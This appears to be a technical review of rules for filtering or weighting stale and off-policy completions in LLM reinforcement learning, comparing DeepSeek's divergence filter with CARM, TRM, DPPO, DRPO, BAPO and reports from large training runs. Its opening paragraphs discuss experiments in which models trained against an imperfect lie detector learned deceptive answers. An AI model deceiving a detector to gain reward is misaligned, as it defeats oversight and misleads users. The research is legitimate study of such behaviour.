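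The exclusions seem more likely to have reduced deception by limiting how much the model learned from a bad reward than by selectively removing penalties for honesty and rewards for deception. Clipping would have that selective effect when the model trains under the lying prompt, because honest text tends to have low ratios and deceptive text high ones. But the random prompts would not sort the text this way, and they worked about as well. A stronger KL penalty could also prevent deception, but the model then gained less of the training reward.

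With a better lie detector, which caught 95% of deceptive answers, ordinary training reduced deception on its own and slightly outperformed recontextualization. Learning less helps when the reward is wrong, but it also limits how much the model gains from a correct reward.

The divergence filter probably wouldn't reproduce the benefit, because it would keep every undetected lie that earned an above-average reward. It might also remove some penalties for lies that the detector caught. The control experiment is still relevant. It excluded completions without using the contrast between prompts, and showed that the contrast wasn't responsible for the improvement. The F-TIS experiments didn't include the equivalent control, a run that drops completions at random.

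## Tests of other rules for limiting off-policy updates

The divergence filter averages log-ratios over a whole failed completion and drops the completion if the average exceeds a threshold. Researchers have also tried other measures of distance, rules for single tokens, and penalties that grow gradually. They rarely compared these with the filter, so most of the evidence about it is indirect.

### Log-ratios that cancel

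Suppose half the tokens in a failed completion have a log-ratio, log(π_θ/μ), of +0.5 and the other half have −0.5. The first half have become 65% more likely and the rest 39% less likely. The average log-ratio is zero, so DeepSeek's filter keeps the completion at any positive threshold, just as it would if the policy had not changed.

Exact cancellation should be unusual in a long completion, because importance ratios average 1 over tokens drawn from the behaviour policy. If every log-ratio were either +0.5 or −0.5, about 38% of the tokens would have +0.5 and 62% would have −0.5 in the long run. The KL estimate would then be about 0.12, far below the threshold of 0.5 that Hugging Face suggests, even though every token's probability would have changed substantially.

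CARM, whose failures-only variant did poorly in an earlier comparison, averages the absolute values of the log-ratios, which gives 0.5 in this example. Zhang and colleagues found a real case in an 8,619-token solution by Qwen3.5-4B. Its average log-ratio was 0.0025 from zero, while the average of the absolute values was 0.0245. The largest contribution from any token was 0.43% of the absolute total, so no single token was responsible. In a batch of 1,024 completions, a filter on the geometric mean kept 355, and CARM would have dropped 195 of those.

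CARM's threshold also limits how many tokens can have changed a lot. Any token with a ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.28 has an absolute log-ratio of at least 0.223, so if the average is at most 0.0198, no more than 8.9% of the tokens can be outside that range.

The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests and four programming tests. IcePop drops only the tokens whose ratio is outside the range 0.5 to 5, while the other three filters drop whole completions. None of the four filters depends on whether a completion succeeded.

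| Filter | Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics | Qwen3.5-9B, mathematics | Qwen3.5-9B, programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 64.1% | 58.4% |
| IcePop | 36.9% | 57.9% | 65.4% |
| Trust Region Masking | 54.8% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Geometric mean | 61.6% | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| CARM | 63.5% | 70.4% | 68.3% |

In mathematics, CARM's largest gain over the geometric mean was 3.13 points, with the 9B model. The two filters dropped about 52% and 53% of completions, so the gain did not come from dropping more of them.

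CARM's gain over the geometric-mean rule depends on the choice of threshold. On the AIME problems, the 9B model scored 77.5% with the best of four CARM thresholds and between 73.0% and 74.2% with the other three. The best geometric-mean threshold gave 74.0%, so CARM would have led by at most 0.2 points with any of the other three.

Whether the filter covers successes seems to matter more than how it averages. Replacing the geometric mean with CARM raised the AIME score by 3.5 points, while limiting CARM to failures lowered it by about 15. Cancellation is a flaw in DeepSeek's measure, but these results are stronger evidence against exempting successes from the filter, as DeepSeek does.

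### The worst token in a completion

Trust Region Masking (TRM) drops a completion if the KL divergence at any position exceeds a threshold. It resembles the veto that Tian and colleagues use, but also applies to successful completions.

The case for TRM starts with the classical bound on how far off-policy training can misjudge the change in expected reward. If δ is the largest KL divergence at any position and T is the number of tokens, the bound is

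T(T − 1) · δ

The bound grows with the square of the sequence length because a change at one position also affects what the model generates later. With δ = 0.0001, the bound is 0.99 for 100 tokens and 1,677 for 4,096. If every reward is between 0 and 1, expected reward cannot change by more than 1, so an error bound of 1,677 does not rule out any possible change.

Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds. One grows with T^1.5 and comes to 35 in the same example. Another also uses the distance between the policies over whole completions, and can be as low as 4.1 if that distance is small, which is about 400 times smaller than the classical bound but still above 1. Li and colleagues call their guarantee non-vacuous, but in their numerical example it could not establish that the policy improves.

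The guarantee also assumes that the divergence stays below the threshold in every context the model could reach. If that were true, TRM would have nothing to drop. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest checking the assumption by measuring the share of completions that TRM keeps, which should be at least 70%. They offer another guarantee without the assumption, but it subtracts the share of dropped completions from the guaranteed improvement. The subtraction would be about 0.5 for filters that drop half the data, as in the CARM experiments.

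A limit on the worst token can also catch a short stretch of very unlikely text that an average would hide. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics and compared TRM with PPO's clipping. The clipped run became unstable. Training was stable when they limited either the worst divergence to 0.05 or the average to 0.001. With looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002, neither rule kept training stable alone, but the two together did. Adding a worst-token limit to DeepSeek's average might therefore help, although Li and colleagues did not test the combination on failed responses only.

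TRM has its own bias against longer completions, because they have more chances to contain a token over the limit. It also did worse than the geometric mean in all three columns of the CARM comparison. That test estimated the divergence as half the squared log-ratio of the sampled token, which takes less compute, and used a fixed threshold of 0.05. A single token with a ratio outside about 0.73 to 1.37 was enough to drop a completion. Zhang and colleagues tuned the thresholds for CARM and the geometric mean but not for TRM.

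MinPRO, the method in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), keeps the completion but gives a token less weight if any earlier token has a very low importance ratio. It uses the smallest earlier ratio because an average would dilute a very low one and a product could become extreme. This targets the tokens that Tian and colleagues found harmful, which are those after an unlikely prefix. MinPRO beat every method it was compared with on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, and it still performed well when the lag was increased so that the data were 256 to 271 updates old.

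### Probability shifts instead of ratios

The importance ratio can be a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, but only about 1% of the total probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 19% has moved, but the ratio is about 0.81 and clipping has no effect.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization), which measures the change in the distribution instead. The simplest version uses the change in the sampled token's probability, |π_θ − μ|. Another version compares the 20 most likely tokens and groups the rest together. DPPO blocks a token's update if the divergence exceeds a threshold and the update would push the token's ratio further from 1. It can therefore block updates only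 to tokens that have become more likely in a success, or less likely in a failure.

One experiment tested which penalties cause collapse. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was trained on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Training with importance ratios and no clipping collapsed. Blocking penalties only on those tokens in failed answers whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 made training stable. The blocked penalties made up no more than 0.5% of the updates. Blocking penalties only for falls of at least 0.8 did not prevent collapse.

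Ordinary clipping would also remove everything this small mask removes. If a probability has fallen by at least 0.5, the ratio is at most 0.5, which is below the usual bound of 0.8. The experiment therefore shows how few penalties can destabilize a run, but it doesn't show that clipping misses them.

DeepSeek's filter would probably miss most of these tokens. When a token's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.40, it adds only 0.0009 to the average log probability ratio of a 1,000-token completion. If clipping already blocks such penalties, any further benefit from the filter must come from other tokens, such as predictable ones after an unlikely prefix.

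This result is compatible with the finding by Tian and colleagues that masking only the most divergent tokens did not help, because the two masks cover different tokens. If a token's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.00001, the ratio is extremely low, but the probability changes by less than 0.5. A fall from 0.95 to 0.40 exceeds 0.5, but the ratio is still 0.42, so the token receives a sizeable penalty in a run without clipping.

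Qi and colleagues suggest that penalizing high-probability tokens damages the model's knowledge. This fits the finding of YSS and colleagues that such penalties are dangerous. However, a token whose probability has fallen by 0.5 may no longer have a high probability under the current policy.

Two other results are relevant to implementing the filter. DPPO collapsed when it measured distance from probabilities recomputed by the training software instead of those recorded during generation, which supports DeepSeek's decision to use the recorded ones. Capping the importance ratio, as F-TIS does, made training collapse sooner. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap biases training because it mainly weakens updates on unlikely tokens.

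The larger experiments used Qwen3-8B-Base and several versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems. DPPO was stable in all five setups and learned faster than GRPO. GRPO and CISPO, which caps importance ratios instead of clipping, were often unstable. On the 30B base model, DPPO did better without reusing the recorded mixture-of-experts selections than the other methods did with them.

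DPPO also allows larger relative changes to unlikely tokens. When Qi and colleagues removed clipping for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned faster. Removing only the lower bound allowed more penalties on these tokens in failed responses. Performance rose quickly at first but later fell as entropy collapsed. Removing both bounds worked best. Penalties on unlikely tokens can therefore help when they are balanced by updates on unlikely tokens in successful responses.

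### Predicting whether an update increases the divergence

DPPO still uses the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update would move the policy further away. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this test can be wrong, because an update also changes the probabilities of other tokens.

For sampled token s, a small step that rewards it changes KL(μ ‖ π_θ) at a rate of

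(π_s − μ_s) + Σ_i π_i (μ_i − π_i)

A penalty reverses the sign. The first term gives the same direction as the ratio, and the sum accounts for the rest of the distribution. The predictive mask blocks an update only if the divergence is above the threshold and the formula predicts that the divergence will rise.

The two rules disagree in this invented example. The last column shows the effect of penalizing token 2 with a step of size η.

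| Token | Behaviour policy | Current policy | Change after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.079η |
| 2 (penalized) | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.043η |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.37 | −0.036η |

Token 2 has already become less likely, so DPPO would block a further penalty. But the squeezing effect moves most of the probability that token 2 loses to token 1, which had fallen from 0.90 to 0.60. The penalty therefore brings the current policy closer to the behaviour policy overall. The KL divergence falls by 0.042η, and the predictive mask allows the update.

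Zhou and colleagues tested the mask on Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and two low-precision setups of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using AIME 2024 and 2025. GRPO collapsed in both 30B setups, while DPPO and the predictive masks stayed stable. The predictive masks scored higher than DPPO in all four settings. They also outscored DPPO with a stricter threshold, although every method scored lower with that threshold.

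The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. In each of 61 repeated trials, about 1,435 tokens were above the threshold, and the two rules disagreed on only 82. When only the predictive rule allowed an update, the divergence then rose 34.2% of the time, compared with 36.9% when only DPPO's rule allowed it. The predictive rule did better in 38 trials, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time if the rules were equally good. It is hard to tell whether such a small difference explains the gains in accuracy.

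DeepSeek's filter also doesn't account for how a penalty would redistribute probability, so it may drop some failures whose penalties would bring the policies closer together.

### A gradual penalty instead of a hard cut

Like clipping, a mask cannot reverse a change that has already happened. DRPO (divergence regularized policy optimization), which Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replaces DPPO's mask with a smooth penalty. If an update would move a token's probability further from the behaviour policy, DRPO multiplies the usual push by

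1 − |π_θ − μ| / δ

If the update would move the probability back, the minus sign becomes a plus, which makes the update stronger. The same rule applies to successes and failures.

The next table shows a token in a failed completion. The behaviour policy gave the token a probability of 0.90, δ is 0.15 for both DPPO and DRPO, and the importance ratio multiplies each entry.

| Current probability | Ordinary clipping | DPPO | DRPO |
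|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.84 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.74 | 1 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A negative weight means that training raises the token's probability even though the completion failed. TOPR also weakens penalties gradually, but its weight never becomes negative, so it cannot reverse a drop in a token's probability.

Yao and colleagues tested DRPO in six settings, with models from 1.5 to 35 billion parameters. In each setting, DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods. GRPO often collapsed when the software used low-precision numbers, which widen the training-inference mismatch. Training with importance ratios and no other restriction sometimes did well but declined in three of the six settings. In the worst case, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy fell from 25% to 17%.

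DRPO's advantage over DPPO's hard cutoff partly reflects tuning. In one low-precision setting, DPPO roughly matched DRPO after Yao and colleagues raised DPPO's threshold from 0.15 to 0.6. On the same 30B model at normal precision, 0.15 was the best DPPO threshold they tried, and DRPO still did better. Applying DRPO's penalty only to tokens outside DPPO's limit worked about as well as applying it to all tokens, so DRPO's main benefit seems to come from pulling those tokens back, which DPPO's filter cannot do.

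The paper's δ value of 12.5 is puzzling. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so the multiplier in the formula would always be between 0.92 and 1.08 and could never become negative. The 12.5 may instead be the strength of the penalty, 1/δ, which would put the limit at a shift of 0.08. Anyone copying the method should check the code before using this value.

The form of the penalty also matters. Ordinary KL penalties did worse than DRPO in all six settings, which Yao and colleagues attribute to their dependence on ratios. But another kind of KL penalty worked well in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026). In runs that refreshed the generating model every 64 updates, it kept its gains at all four sizes from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. CISPO and an ordinary policy gradient also used importance weights, but both had large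 drops at 8 and 32 billion.

### Limits for a whole batch

*Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2025) introduced M2PO, which limits the second moment of the importance weights. A second moment is an average of squares, so increases and decreases in probability cannot cancel, and the largest changes count most. The limit doesn't depend on whether a completion succeeded. M2PO can train on data 256 updates old, which suggests that age alone is a poor reason to discard a completion.

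*BAPO* (2025) targets the balance between successes and failures. Xi, Guo and colleagues found that failures supplied most of the policy-gradient loss, partly because models write longer answers to difficult questions. If three successes have 500 tokens each and nine failures have 1,000 each, GRPO's advantages balance across completions, but the successes account for only a third of the total weight across tokens.

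BAPO adjusts the clipping range before each update until successes supply at least 40% of the loss or the range reaches its limits. The upper bound starts at 1.2 and can rise to 3, which lets more tokens from successes contribute. The lower bound starts at 0.6 and can rise to 0.9, which stops penalties on tokens from failures after a smaller drop in their probability.

Xi and colleagues trained two of their own mathematics models this way. The scores are averages over AIME 2024 and 2025.

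| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 62.9% | 64.2% | 66.7% |
| 32B | 81.3% | 81.7% | 83.5% |

A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved more, scoring 66.0% on MATH with BAPO and 58.4% with GRPO. BAPO was also more stable than GRPO with partial rollouts.

In a separate test with fixed bounds, raising the upper bound improved performance, while lowering the lower bound hurt performance and made entropy fall faster. This agrees with the softmax algebra, because lowering the lower bound admits more penalties on unlikely tokens. YSS and colleagues found that stricter lower clipping alone did not help, so much of BAPO's benefit may come from learning more from successes.

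The divergence filter also shifts the balance towards successes, but how far depends on how many failures exceed its threshold. BAPO's results support some rebalancing but not dropping every failure, since BAPO's target still allows failures to supply up to 60% of the loss.

### How the rules compare

M2PO and BAPO appeared in October 2025, two months before DeepSeek described its filter. The later papers could have included the filter as a baseline, but none did. The CARM paper came closest to testing it, with separate tests of a geometric mean and a failures-only rule.

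| Rule | What it limits | Are successes and failures treated differently? | Was the divergence filter a baseline? | Implication for the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARM | Average absolute log-ratio | No | Only related versions | Opposite changes can hide drift, and stale successes may need filtering |
| TRM | Largest divergence in a completion | No | No | An average can miss one extreme token |
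| DPPO | Change in the distribution at a token | Only in the direction it blocks | No | A few large falls in probability can cause collapse |
| Predictive mask | Updates that would raise the divergence | Only in the direction it blocks | No | Some penalties bring the policies closer |
| DRPO | Change in a token's probability | Only in the direction it weakens | No | Pulling tokens back can work better than a hard cut |
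| M2PO | Second moment of the importance weights | Not in the measure itself | No | Very old data can still be useful |
| BAPO | Balance of successes and failures | Yes | No | Weakening failures may be enough |

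## Reports from large training runs

DeepSeek used the divergence filter in a much larger run than any experiment above. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes thousands of reinforcement learning steps and a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pre-training cost. Developers can rarely afford to repeat a run of this size with one component removed, so their reports contain few controlled comparisons. But the reports can reveal problems that appear only in longer runs.

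### DeepSeek's evidence for its filter

DeepSeek states that the filter improved stability in certain training scenarios that would otherwise have been unstable. This implies that someone compared training with and without it, but DeepSeek doesn't describe the scenarios or show reward curves. It also doesn't claim that the filter raised final accuracy.

The same run had other protections against instability. During training, DeepSeek reused the mixture-of-experts selections recorded during generation, a practice it calls crucial for stable training and had followed since an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3-0324. It also excluded the same tokens in training that top-p sampling had excluded during generation, and it credits the combination of top-p sampling and this matching exclusion with keeping the model's language consistent. Random language switching is one kind of malformed output, so this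 step may have prevented some of the gibberish that the filter is meant to prevent.

DeepSeek also corrected the KL penalty that keeps the policy near its frozen copy. With the usual estimator, the penalty pushes a sampled token's log-probability up with a strength of π_ref/π_θ − 1. If the frozen copy gives the token a probability of 0.1 and the current policy gives it 0.001, the strength is 99. DeepSeek reports that such large pushes made updates noisy, lowered the quality of later samples and destabilized training. It therefore multiplies the estimator by the importance ratio ρ, which changes the strength to ρ · log(π_ref/π_θ). In the same example, that is about 4.6 on fresh data, where ρ = 1.

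Training on failures could produce many such tokens, since it lowers their probability and the KL penalty then pushes that probability back up. Some of the damage that seems to come from failures might therefore come from a penalty that pushes too hard, and correcting the penalty would reduce that damage without any filter.

The run is good evidence that a large model can train successfully with the filter on. It is weak evidence that the model needs the filter, because the run included so many other changes that we can't tell how much the filter contributed.

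### Collapse on fresh completions

The measure in DeepSeek's filter may have originally been developed to address training-inference mismatch. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) say in the blog post *When Speed Kills Stability* that DeepSeek adopted their method of masking whole completions by the geometric mean of the token ratios.

Researchers at ByteDance developed a method for filtering these samples after four GRPO runs failed. The runs trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems using tools over several turns. Each step used 64 prompts with 16 completions each. Some runs made one update on all 1,024 completions, and the others made four updates on 256 each. In all four runs, training went well for a while, then the gradients suddenly exploded and the model collapsed.

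The usual fixes did not help. The runs with one update per batch also failed, so Liu and colleagues looked for a cause outside the algorithm and settled on the mismatch between the two programs.

Like the earlier run on Countdown, these failures show that training can collapse without stale data. They are weaker evidence that mismatch was the cause, since gradients can also explode for other reasons, and they don't show whether failed completions did more harm than successful ones. The revised post limits its claims to the runs that support them and corrects several derivations and readings of graphs. It also mentions a crash in another training setup that masking by the geometric mean resolved, but one case is only anecdotal support for the filter.

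### When the ratio and clipping are enough

In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), Zheng, Dang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team report the most carefully controlled of the large experiments, which used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 mathematics problems. They deliberately made the mismatch between generation and training large by generating text in 8-bit precision and training in 16-bit.

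The team reasoned that token ratios approximate the exact ratio for a whole completion less well as mismatch or staleness grows, so they expected anything that keeps both small to make training more stable.

They tested two ways of keeping the mixture-of-experts selections fixed. "Training routing" in the table reuses the selections that the training program makes with the old weights. "Inference routing" reuses those that the inference program made while generating the completion, as DeepSeek does. Every update used 1,024 completions.

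| Updates per batch | Setup | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Importance ratio | Stable, with the best performance |
| 1 | Importance ratio and inference routing | Less mismatch, but no gain in performance |
| 1 | No importance ratio, with or without inference routing | Rapid collapse |
| 2 or 4 | No clipping, or no fixed routing | Early collapse |
| 2 | Clipping and fixed routing | Training routing did better |
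| 4 or 8 | Clipping and fixed routing | Inference routing did better, and training routing did not stay stable |

Zheng and colleagues suggest why the better kind of routing depends on the number of updates per batch. Training routing leaves the model unaltered during the first update on each batch, while inference routing alters it from the start. Avoiding that alteration may matter more than reducing the mismatch when there are only two updates per batch, but may matter less when there are more.

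None of these runs used a divergence filter. They trained on failed completions, except where clipping blocked the penalty, and the best setup trained successfully even with eight updates per batch. This suggests that moderate staleness doesn't require dropping whole failed completions if the importance ratio, clipping and routing are handled correctly. The runs are weaker evidence about the 1,024 updates per batch that Tian and colleagues tried, or about completions from another model.

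When the team removed the importance ratio from training with one update per batch, the runs collapsed and entropy fell sharply, so mismatch doesn't always lead to random text. Once training was stable, runs with different amounts of staleness reached similar peak performance. A filter that only stabilizes training might therefore help a model reach its usual peak without raising it.

### Removing the mismatch at its source

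If a mismatch between the training and inference programs causes collapse, a developer could make both compute identical probabilities instead of dropping completions afterwards. The probabilities can differ because computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. Fast inference programs change the order depending on how many requests they are processing, which slightly changes a token's probability.

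*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes low-level routines that give exactly the same output for a token wherever it sits in a batch. DeepSeek designed them to match bit for bit across pre-training, post-training and inference. To do this, it gave up some common, fast ways of splitting a long sum across several processors, because they change the order of addition, and wrote replacements that recover most of the lost speed. DeepSeek says the routines help with debugging, stability analysis and consistent post-training, but does not claim that they prevent collapse.

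The ByteDance runs make this approach attractive because they failed even on fresh data after the usual fixes. In the Qwen runs, however, the importance ratio was enough to stabilize training on fresh data despite a large mismatch, so exact agreement isn't always necessary. Reducing the mismatch through routing did not prevent the runs without the ratio from failing.

But fixing the routing removes only part of the mismatch and changes the policy that training optimizes. The Qwen experiments did not test the case where the programs agree exactly, in which every ratio on fresh data would be 1 and there would be nothing to correct.

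Exact agreement would also not reduce staleness. Where staleness accounts for most of the log-ratio, removing the mismatch would hardly change which samples the filter removes. Removing the mismatch would matter more for long completions under a strict threshold on the summed log-ratio.

### INTELLECT-3 and filtering on both signs

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes training a mixture-of-experts model using masks that do not depend on whether a completion succeeded. The model has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. Each training step used 256 prompts with 16 completions each, and a completion could fill a context of 65,536 tokens.

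The machines generating completions received new weights while they were still running, so several versions of the policy could contribute to one completion. The developers discarded any completion generated by more than eight versions. Each step took about 25 minutes and would have taken more than twice as long without updating the weights mid-completion.

For each token, they divided the current policy's probability by the one recorded by the inference program. They dropped the token if this ratio was outside 0.5 to 5, and dropped the whole completion if any token's ratio was below 10⁻⁵.

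The token mask removes some tokens that ordinary clipping would keep in the update. In a failed completion, it removes tokens with ratios above 5. In a successful completion, it removes tokens that have become less than half as likely, which clipping would continue to reinforce.

The rule for whole completions closely resembles the veto that Tian and colleagues tested on failures, but its threshold is ten times lower and it also covers successes. Like the veto, it can catch a single very unlikely token that DeepSeek's average would miss.

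Senghaas and colleagues call the two-sided mask critical and warn that mismatch can crash a run after several days if it isn't addressed. At the pace of their main run, two days is about 115 steps, more than twice the length of the F-TIS experiments. Such reports are worth taking seriously despite their lack of controls, because a short experiment could end before the problem appears.

The account doesn't show which mask prevented the crashes, or whether dropping only failures would have worked as well. The CARM experiments by Zhang and colleagues support ignoring the advantage's sign when masking, but their results were mixed for a token mask with the same range of 0.5 to 5.

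INTELLECT-3 reports one comparison of algorithms on data up to eight steps old. GSPO collapsed, while CISPO, the algorithm INTELLECT-3 used at the time, did not. GSPO uses the same geometric mean as DeepSeek's filter, but as a clipped weight rather than to decide which failures to drop. It never collapsed in the experiments by YSS and colleagues, so its stability appears to depend heavily on the setup. The comparison came before the final masks, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

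The final run stayed stable, and rewards were still rising when it ended, which is evidence for the combination of masks, staleness limit and training software as a whole.

### ROME and weaker penalties on failures

ROME is an agent model that uses tools for tasks such as repairing software. Its developers weakened the updates from failures instead of dropping them. In *Let It Flow* (2025), they say they followed TOPR in applying truncated importance weights only to failures. They argue that large numbers of failures can otherwise squeeze probability onto useless tokens and cause collapse. This explanation has the same weakness as the one Blagoev and colleagues give, because the squeezing effect usually favours the most likely token.

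ROME also uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of TOPR's product, which makes the protection much weaker. The table shows the weight on a failed completion of 1,000 tokens. The DeepSeek column assumes a threshold of 0.5 and leaves out clipping and token ratios.

| Average log(μ/π) | TOPR | ROME | DeepSeek's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.1 | Practically 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
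| 0.5 | Practically 0 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 1.0 | Practically 0 | 0.37 | 0 |

ROME's weight still approaches zero if the policy moves far enough, so the objective has an upper bound. But integrating the weight shows that the maximum gain from making one failure less likely is T times larger than with TOPR, or 1,000 times in this example. The policy could move very far before the penalty stopped.

ROME's formula multiplies each update by the reward, so a failure with a reward of zero has no effect whatever its weight. The weighting therefore matters only if some completions receive a negative reward. The formal description of the reward mentions positive feedback when a solution passes every test but gives no value for failure, so it is unclear whether any do.

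ROME's developers compared their baseline with a version that divides each completion into chunks, usually ending with a tool call, and computes the weights, masks and discounted rewards for each chunk. The chunked version had steadier gradients and better scores. Both versions reduced the influence of failures only, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of that choice. Both also used a separate mask for training-inference mismatch, which applied to successes as well.

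ROME's developers found that many harmful completions came from faulty environments, for example when an outside service failed temporarily or a tool gave inconsistent answers. They discarded these completions and generated replacements. A divergence filter would keep such a completion if the current policy had just generated it, because the token probabilities don't show that the reward is wrong.

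### What later models did with the filter

Technical reports from 2026 show no general move towards DeepSeek's original rule. *GLM-5* (2026) describes asynchronous training of a coding and search agent with upper and lower limits on each token's probability ratio. This ratio compares the current policy directly with the probabilities recorded during generation, so the developers don't need to keep old copies of the model. They also pass the exact tokens from the inference program to the trainer, because a trainer that received text and split it into tokens again might split it differently and assign probabilities to tokens that the model never wrote.

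*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a similar two-sided token mask with one completion per prompt instead of a group, and reports stable training for thousands of steps. That is longer than most of the small experiments, but the mask's effect is harder to judge because the group size also changed.

*MusaCoder* (2026), a report on a model that writes low-level programs for graphics processors, introduces a method called MirrorPop. It still masks whole completions, but it replaces the average with a measure that uses the size of each change in probability and ignores its direction. This addresses the same cancellation problem as CARM, and the change suggests that the developers thought the problem mattered in practice.

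DeepSeek later trained specialist models for DeepSeek-V4 with GRPO, adapting the DeepSeek-V3.2 pipeline and keeping similar settings. DeepSeek may have kept the filter too, but *DeepSeek-V4* does not mention it in its description of this stage, so we can't be sure.

The filter doesn't apply to the next stage of DeepSeek-V4's training. DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own completions and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Training doesn't compare rewards, so no completion has a negative advantage. DeepSeek rejected a version that uses fewer computing resources by estimating the difference between the models' probabilities from the sampled token alone and treating it as an advantage, because this makes gradients noisy and often destabilizes training.

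By September 2026, DeepSeek had made generation asynchronous for nearly all its reinforcement learning and distillation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a cap on how off-policy the training data can be and a mask that removes excessively stale tokens. The description of the mask mentions neither the sign of the advantage nor a KL threshold. DeepSeek still reuses the recorded expert selections, joining them when several versions of the model wrote parts of one completion.

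A mask based on token age could behave differently from the original filter. Suppose an old version of the model generated the first 4,000 tokens of a failed completion and a recent version generated the remaining 6,000. The mask might remove the first part and still penalize the second. If the current policy would no longer generate that opening, the remaining tokens are in the situation that Tian and colleagues linked to collapse. The original filter would drop the whole completion only if its average log-ratio was high enough. The RollVerify experiments suggest that age is a worse criterion than changes in probability.

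DeepSeek attributes essentially all of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's post-training gains to better tasks and environments, and says it introduced no new training algorithm. The model's benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the token mask works better or worse than the filter from DeepSeek-V3.2.
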